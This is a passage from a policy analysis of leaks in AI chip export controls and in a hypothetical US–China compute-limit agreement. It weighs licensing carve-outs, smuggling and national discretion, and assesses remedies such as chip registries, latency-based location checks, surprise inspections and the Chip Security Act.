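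Carve-outs let through large quantities of chips without anyone having to lie. They could also grow very quickly, since licensed sales of three million H200s would more than double China's compute. The firms that profit are among the most influential in the United States, and the US government takes a share of the revenue from licensed chips. In a regime with many members, every country whose data centres serve many Chinese customers would have a reason to ask for exceptions too.

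The main objection is that Washington can close a carve-out without asking other governments, as it tried to do for large rentals in November 2026. China has also limited the leak by discouraging firms from buying the H20.

ChinaTalk adds that long communication delays probably make rented chips in Southeast Asia unsuitable for large training runs. This is less convincing, because the distance to Beijing hardly affects a job that a Chinese developer runs entirely inside one data centre in Malaysia.

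| Gap | How much could pass | Would anyone notice? | Does closing it need the consent of those who profit? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing carve-outs | About 1.4 million H100-equivalents so far, and millions more if licensed sales expand | Sales yes, rentals often not | Partly: Washington can act alone, but its own firms and budget benefit | 1 |
| National discretion | Little finished compute so far, but potentially millions a year by 2028 | Usually | Yes, unless Washington can force its allies | 2 |
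| Firm incentives | About 0.7 million smuggled, plus up to 0.6 million in TSMC's dies | Often late or never | No, but transit countries must help | 3 |

Carve-outs rank first because they have already let a great deal through and could quickly let through more. National discretion could eventually matter more, but only if governments that have so far held back the most important goods change their policy. This order is only slightly more likely to be right than the reverse. The case for ranking firm incentives last is somewhat stronger, because the need for concealment limits how much smugglers can move.

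This order could change. National discretion would rank first if BIS refused most licences for Chinese tenants and Congress stopped sales of advanced chips, because carve-outs would shrink. It would also rank first if South Korea began selling HBM to China freely, or if the Netherlands allowed EUV exports. Firm incentives could rank first if smuggling is near the top of Epoch AI's range, at 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the estimated total that has passed through carve-outs.

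### If China is a member

China now has good reason to welcome smuggled chips, but as a member of a mutual-restraint regime it would have promised to stop unregistered chips at its border and punish those who sold them. The two governments would also have a reason to report each other's offenders. Smuggling to countries outside the agreement would continue, but the few firms that make advanced chips would all be under the authority of members or their partners. China's chip factories would also be subject to the rules, instead of being a source of supply outside them.

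However, a much smaller leak would matter. In a denial regime, a thousand chips are a tiny addition to a rival's stock. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, they could be enough for a serious breach. If training used 40 percent of an H100's 989 trillion operations a second, a thousand hidden H100s would reach the ban's limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

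or about 29 days. Ten thousand would take three days. Scher and colleagues set the limit low as a precaution, so breaking it wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model. But each side would have to wonder what else the other had trained.

Obsolescence also gives less protection under a fixed compute limit than in a denial regime. Smuggled chips lose value in a denial regime because rivals keep buying better ones. Under a fixed limit, a hidden cluster only has to exceed that limit, so it stays useful for as long as its chips work.

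A small hidden cluster of AI chips would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers have used company records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Another 1.12 million are known only to have Chinese owners, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be less than 1 percent of that 1.12 million.

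Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on preventing violations at monitored sites. They think inspectors could prevent such violations and track new chips even if dangerous models came to need much less compute. The search for hidden chips would fail first. If tracking works, though, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because any chips made later would be tracked.

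That analysis covers technical feasibility but not sovereignty, the source of national discretion. Most existing chips would enter the regime through declarations by governments and companies, and a member's own police would help find the rest. Norway and Japan were slow to discover the sales to Leningrad even though neither government had ordered them. A government that had hidden a cluster itself could supply false records, provide electricity and keep inspectors away on grounds of national security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites because verification there could be much harder. A government planning to cheat would prefer such sites for that reason.

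Either China or the United States could have the most reason to cheat. China would if it thought the terms fixed it in second place, but the United States would be giving up a lead and would have more compute in which to hide violations. By ChinaTalk's figures, 1 percent of the compute inside China is about 18,000 H100-equivalents, while 1 percent of the compute in the rest of the world, much of it American or open to American customers, is about 180,000. Each government would also be responsible for policing its own country, whose violations might benefit it most.

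The draft agreement explicitly supports independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither country would have to rely on the other's word. Inspectors would have continuous access to chips at first, members could demand inspections at short notice, and whistleblowers could expose a secret programme. CoCom had no comparable measures. But every inspection would take place on the territory of a government that could delay or refuse it, so these measures would reduce national discretion without removing it.

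Carve-outs are less dangerous here because they apply to both sides. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep together without monitoring, would take 18 days to reach the level of training above which a run needs approval, and about five years to reach the banned level. Someone could also spread a job across many groups of 16. The larger problem is that better methods make a fixed amount of computing more useful each year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research too, but compliance with that would be much harder to verify than the location of a chip. Lowering the limits would require both leading members to agree, and their companies would give up profitable work.

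| Gap | How much could pass | Would anyone notice? | Does closing it need the consent of those who profit? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National discretion | A hidden cluster of 1,000 to 10,000 chips could break the main limit within a month | Doubtful below about 10 megawatts | Yes: the government that might cheat must admit inspectors | 1 |
| Licensing carve-outs | Small clusters, and better models below the limits each year | Clusters sometimes, new methods rarely | Yes: both leading members must agree to lower limits | 2 |
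| Firm incentives | Probably less than now, because China would police its own buyers | More often than now | No, if governments want to enforce the rules | 3 |

The case for ranking national discretion first is stronger here than the case for any position in the ranking for denial, even though it rests on reasoning about an agreement nobody has tried. A government that cheats has to fool only the foreign inspectors, whereas a company that cheats also has to fool its own government.

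That ranking would change if foreign inspectors could confirm what every chip was doing without relying on the host government. Carve-outs would then probably come first, since the agreed limits would determine what each side could still do openly. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell steeply, firms' incentives would come first, because a company could break the rules with a few racks of chips and even its own government might not know.

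## What would make a compute regime leak less?

Most recent research on tightening chip controls is about smuggling, although licensing carve-outs have probably let more compute through. Smuggling is easier to work on because engineers and auditors can hinder it without asking a government to give up a power or a company to give up a lawful sale.

### Registries and customer checks

BIS knows what exporters say they shipped, but not which chips a data centre holds now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. An inspector could then look for particular chips, and BIS could notice when two companies' reports contradicted each other. A complete registry would need reports from hundreds of small resellers abroad, and some governments might not make them cooperate.

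A registry by itself wouldn't have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme, because it would have listed Company-1 as the owner of the servers, as the false paperwork did. A registry is useful mainly as a basis for other checks.

In an enhanced customer check, the seller searches company filings for hidden owners and compares the order with the buyer's usual business before making the sale. That comparison should have exposed Janford Realtor, the property company in the Tampa case that had never sold a property. It would have worked less well on Company-1, which allegedly had false leases to show that it needed the servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of enhanced checks as medium and that of comparisons with the buyer's line of business as low.

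Sellers also have a legal reason not to investigate their customers too closely. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. But under BIS's guidance, companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not avoid finding out.

Nvidia reportedly now requires neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to name their customers before it allocates them any chips (report cited in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). This could reveal a Chinese customer before the chips leave the factory, but a neocloud can take on new customers after delivery.

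### Why a fast reply shows that a chip is near

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. To check a chip in Malaysia, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place nearby sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

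greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from the Malaysian state of Johor, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor.

The true distance is usually well below the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining delays from several servers. The estimate can be precise enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, since Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool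 Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

A smuggler who adds delay only makes the chip seem farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast private line could make it seem nearer. Such a line can fool a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses the speed of light as its limit. In a more serious attack, the smuggler would extract the chip's key and load it into a device in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in China. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

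The method works only while a chip is switched on and connected. Smuggled chips can stop responding, so BIS would have to treat a missing response as a warning and send someone to inspect. In the Super Micro case, the dummy servers could not have signed a random number. Missing responses from the real servers could have raised the alarm about three months before the August 2025 audit, in which the dummies allegedly passed for the real ones.

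Chips in crates can't respond either. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Timed signals are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the software built into the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of CSET's study of the subject. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results.

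On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for tracking chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool combines data from the servers with signal delays. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) says that BIS can use the records in audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement, which does not apply to every foreign buyer.

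### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It is one of three chip bills, along with the MATCH Act, that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill.

The committee's text would accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including software, firmware, hardware and physical checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and timed signals. The Commerce Department would choose, and one mechanism would be enough, so how well the law works depends heavily on that choice. If the department accepts statements by companies, it will again be relying on the word of people who may profit from smuggling.

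*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a supporter of stricter rules, quotes the deadlines in the committee's text. The dates below assume the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | December 2027 |
| Companies must report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | December 2027 |
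| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

The 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first two steps. Researchers disagree about how long the work would take. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of as little as six months for timed signals, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. The second estimate is for treaties between rivals, which may need more security than export enforcement does.

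The text also lets the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to. Without such a registry, inspectors would often not know which chips should be on a site. The bill applies only to chips that are exported or change hands abroad after the rule takes effect, so it does nothing about chips already in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral,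 but Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool two and a half weeks later makes it easier to believe. "Untested" was also too strong, because researchers had already shown a simple version of timed signals working on H100 chips.

### Why inspectors should come unannounced

The bill's mechanisms include "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman points out that the word doesn't require audits to be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare.

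Suppose a company should have 1,000 chips at each of five sites but has secretly sold 4,000 of them. If inspectors visit one site a month on known dates, the company can truck its remaining 1,000 chips from site to site and pass every time. An unannounced visit to a random site has an 80 percent chance of finding the chips missing. Unannounced visits to two different sites on the same day would always find a shortage, because the company has only enough chips left to fill one.

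Random sampling also reduces the work. If a share d of a buyer's chips is missing and an inspector checks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Prosecutors say at least $510 million of Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers, about a fifth, went to China. At that rate, a check of ten random chips would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, a 90 percent chance would require checking about 230 chips, so sampling is much better at finding large schemes than small ones.

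Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers for signs of tampering and confirming the identities of the staff present, in addition to checking that the equipment runs. They also propose that BIS ask owners to send in specific, randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would ship each chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, where staff would test and return it. Data centres already replace failed chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so an occasional request shouldn't disrupt them much.

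Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections highly effective, but CSET's researchers judged that they fall short on security. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. Video inspections cost less than visits, but someone could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

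BIS had one officer for Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025, so it could not run many surprise visits itself. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, almost twice its 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS also accredit private auditors. BIS would do better to assign these auditors than to let companies choose them, because a dishonest company would look for a lenient auditor, as prosecutors say Super Micro's Steven Chang did.

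### Stopping members from undercutting each other

No tracking system would have affected the German sale to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute, because Germany allowed it. A binding no-undercut rule, which Wassenaar lacks, would have blocked it for a set period.

In the earlier example of four governments that each have an 80 percent chance of refusing a buyer, the buyer finds a willing supplier 59 percent of the time. If the first refusal binds all four, the buyer succeeds only if the first government it asks approves the sale, which happens 20 percent of the time. But a buyer who knows which government is most lenient will ask that one first, and the rule has no effect if that government approves.

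The rule would take away some of governments' freedom to decide for themselves, and they could misuse it. A country without a supplier of its own could block other countries' sales by announcing refusals, without losing any sales itself. Only refusals of genuine applications should therefore count. The rule also would not affect sales that every member approves.

For the rule to work, members would need to see each other's refusals almost at once. Wassenaar's members have up to 60 days to report a refusal, and that deadline covers only the more sensitive items. A shared database could list refusals and approvals by buyer. It could also add up one Chinese company's rentals from unconnected data centres in several countries. Shared records would have done little to stop Toshiba and Kongsberg, though, because both firms misled their own governments about what they were selling. Companies would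 also worry that rivals would learn who their customers were.

Joint inspections could expose some false records. A BIS officer who knows what a B300 server should look like can't force entry to a warehouse in Thailand, so the officer would need to work with Thai police, who may have that power but lack the technical knowledge. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case in 1987, Japanese and Norwegian police established the facts within weeks once they used their search powers. The host government could still refuse to take part.

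### Help for transit states and a new CoCom

CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Training and equipment would help customs services in some grey-zone countries. But these countries would probably respond more to better access to technology, as neutral states did after the 1985 US law offered them quicker licensing.

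Washington could make a similar offer to Malaysia, Thailand and the other countries that now need licences for advanced chips. It could drop the requirement for any country that adopted matching controls and let inspectors in. Honest buyers there now have to wait like everyone else. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a Malaysian office, worries about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Under such an offer, Washington would lose some control over who gets chips, and a country that earned a lot from re-exports might still enforce its new controls weakly.

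Some analysts want a new organisation. *COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari, 2024) suggests a committee modelled on CoCom. Allies would discuss controls there before Washington issued them, and chip companies would attend as observers. The committee could include countries that don't make chipmaking equipment but may serve as transit points. CSIS reports that other experts favour small groups, similar to the G7, with members such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands.

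A forum like this could reduce the resentment that surprise American rules cause. But if companies hear about a control months in advance, their customers can stockpile, a danger Bhandari acknowledges. Companies could also use their seats to lobby for exceptions.

Consultation alone would leave each government free to license what it liked. CoCom's members could veto each other's sales, and the same rule today would let the Netherlands block US H200 exports to China. Washington is unlikely to accept that while it asks for more power over ASML. Without a veto, a new CoCom would probably improve the control lists more than the licensing.

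### Exceptions that expire

BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and that position stayed largely unchanged until November 2026. If the exception had expired every three years, officials would have had to reconsider it five times by 2024. They might have renewed it each time, but the 2024 review would have come after the first chip controls of 2022. With an expiry date, those who benefit from an exception have to argue for keeping it, and officials don't have to find the time and political support to end it.

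The drawback of time-limited permission is uncertainty. A company won't build a data centre that needs ten years to pay for itself if its permission lasts only one year, so reviews every two or three years seem more practical than annual ones. Exceptions can also become routine, as they did under CoCom.

A government could make growth in approvals easier to notice by reporting every quarter how much processing power it had licensed, for which countries and under which exceptions, without naming buyers. If CoCom had published such figures in the 1970s, legislators could have seen approvals double to more than a thousand a year. The reports also have to include sales that need no licence. Between 1995 and 1997, the number of American computer licences fell by almost 90 percent because the rules had become looser, and someone who saw only the licence figures might have thought trade had collapsed.

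A legislature can use figures to decide when to step in, though figures alone don't stop a sale. The AI Overwatch Act, another chip bill headed for the defence bill, would give Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced chips, Faisal reports. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Counting total compute

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between limits on processing speed and limits on total compute, which is speed multiplied by time. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP for rented chips is a limit on speed. It lets a Chinese tenant rent about 760 H100s, which at 40 percent of their top speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in 38 days and ten times as many in just over a year. A limit on total compute would cap the number of operations, however long the tenant ran the chips.

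A limit on the combined performance of a buyer's chips would also have covered the H800, which fell outside the 2022 rule because its link to other chips was slower. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used have a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the current rental threshold.

These limits on total compute are harder to enforce than a limit on a single chip. Cloud companies would have to record each customer's use, and someone would have to combine the records and find out which customers had the same owner. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes a lot of compute, so a high total doesn't prove that anyone trained a new one. Training methods keep improving, so the limit also needs an expiry date.

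### Checking limits between rivals

If China and the United States limited their own compute, each would need evidence of compliance that didn't come from the other's government. Researchers have proposed several ways to get it, but only some exist in practice.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests attaching recording devices to the cables inside a data centre. Experts from both countries would first examine the devices, which would then record a random sample of the data passing between servers as evidence of what the chips had been doing. If the operator declared a model, inspectors could test it on separate chips that both sides trusted. They could also trace randomly chosen chips from the factory to their destruction, to make sure nobody was collecting them for a secret cluster.

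*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording idea into an outline design for a gateway that a cluster's traffic would pass through. It does not address how to find undeclared chips.

A more ambitious proposal is to build the controls into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-resistant processor next to the AI chip that would enforce agreed rules and could also confirm the chip's location. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, existing protections in chips such as the H100 are probably too weak for this kind of use, so the design may need new chips. Tens of millions of older chips would still be in service for years.

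| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established, though Super Micro's alleged dummies fooled one |
| Timed signals | Demonstrated on H100s, and part of a tool that covers over 100,000 chips |
| Random requests to send in chips | Proposed |
| Central chip registry | Proposed, though some approved data centres already report inventories to BIS |
| Recording traffic inside a cluster | Outline design |
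| Tamper-resistant processors that enforce rules | Design |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Even the tested ones have mostly faced cooperative owners and, at worst, smugglers. A government that wanted to cheat could spend far more than smugglers can on extracting keys or building fake sites.

Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it concentrated on inspecting facilities. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country. An AI agreement would likewise need satellite images, trade data and whistleblowers as well as devices in data centres.

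### Privacy, security and lost customers

Timed signals give only an imprecise location for a chip, reveal little about what it is doing, and don't expose the customer's data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the hardware works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Customer lists and records of rented compute are much more intrusive, because they can show a competitor or a foreign government who is building what.

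This limited view is also a weakness, because location checks don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same. That is a good reason not to expect location checks to control remote access, but a weaker argument against using them to find smuggled chips.

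Nvidia has warned that back doors and kill switches, which would let an outsider disable a chip, would make its products less secure. Locating chips with timed signals requires neither. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier text under which the bill could not be read as requiring a kill switch. But Foster plans a further bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. A foreign customer could reasonably fear that a system for locating chips would later be used to switch them off.

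That fear could cost American companies sales. Transformer describes the argument that tracking would push buyers towards Huawei. The effect may be small in China, because Beijing was already discouraging purchases of American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology found that even licensed sales of H200s did not appear to be changing China's effort to replace them.

Buyers outside China have few alternatives to US chips for now, because Huawei makes too few, but by 2030 it might have some to spare. The Chip Security Act's stronger mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2030, when customers who disliked them might find it easier to buy elsewhere.
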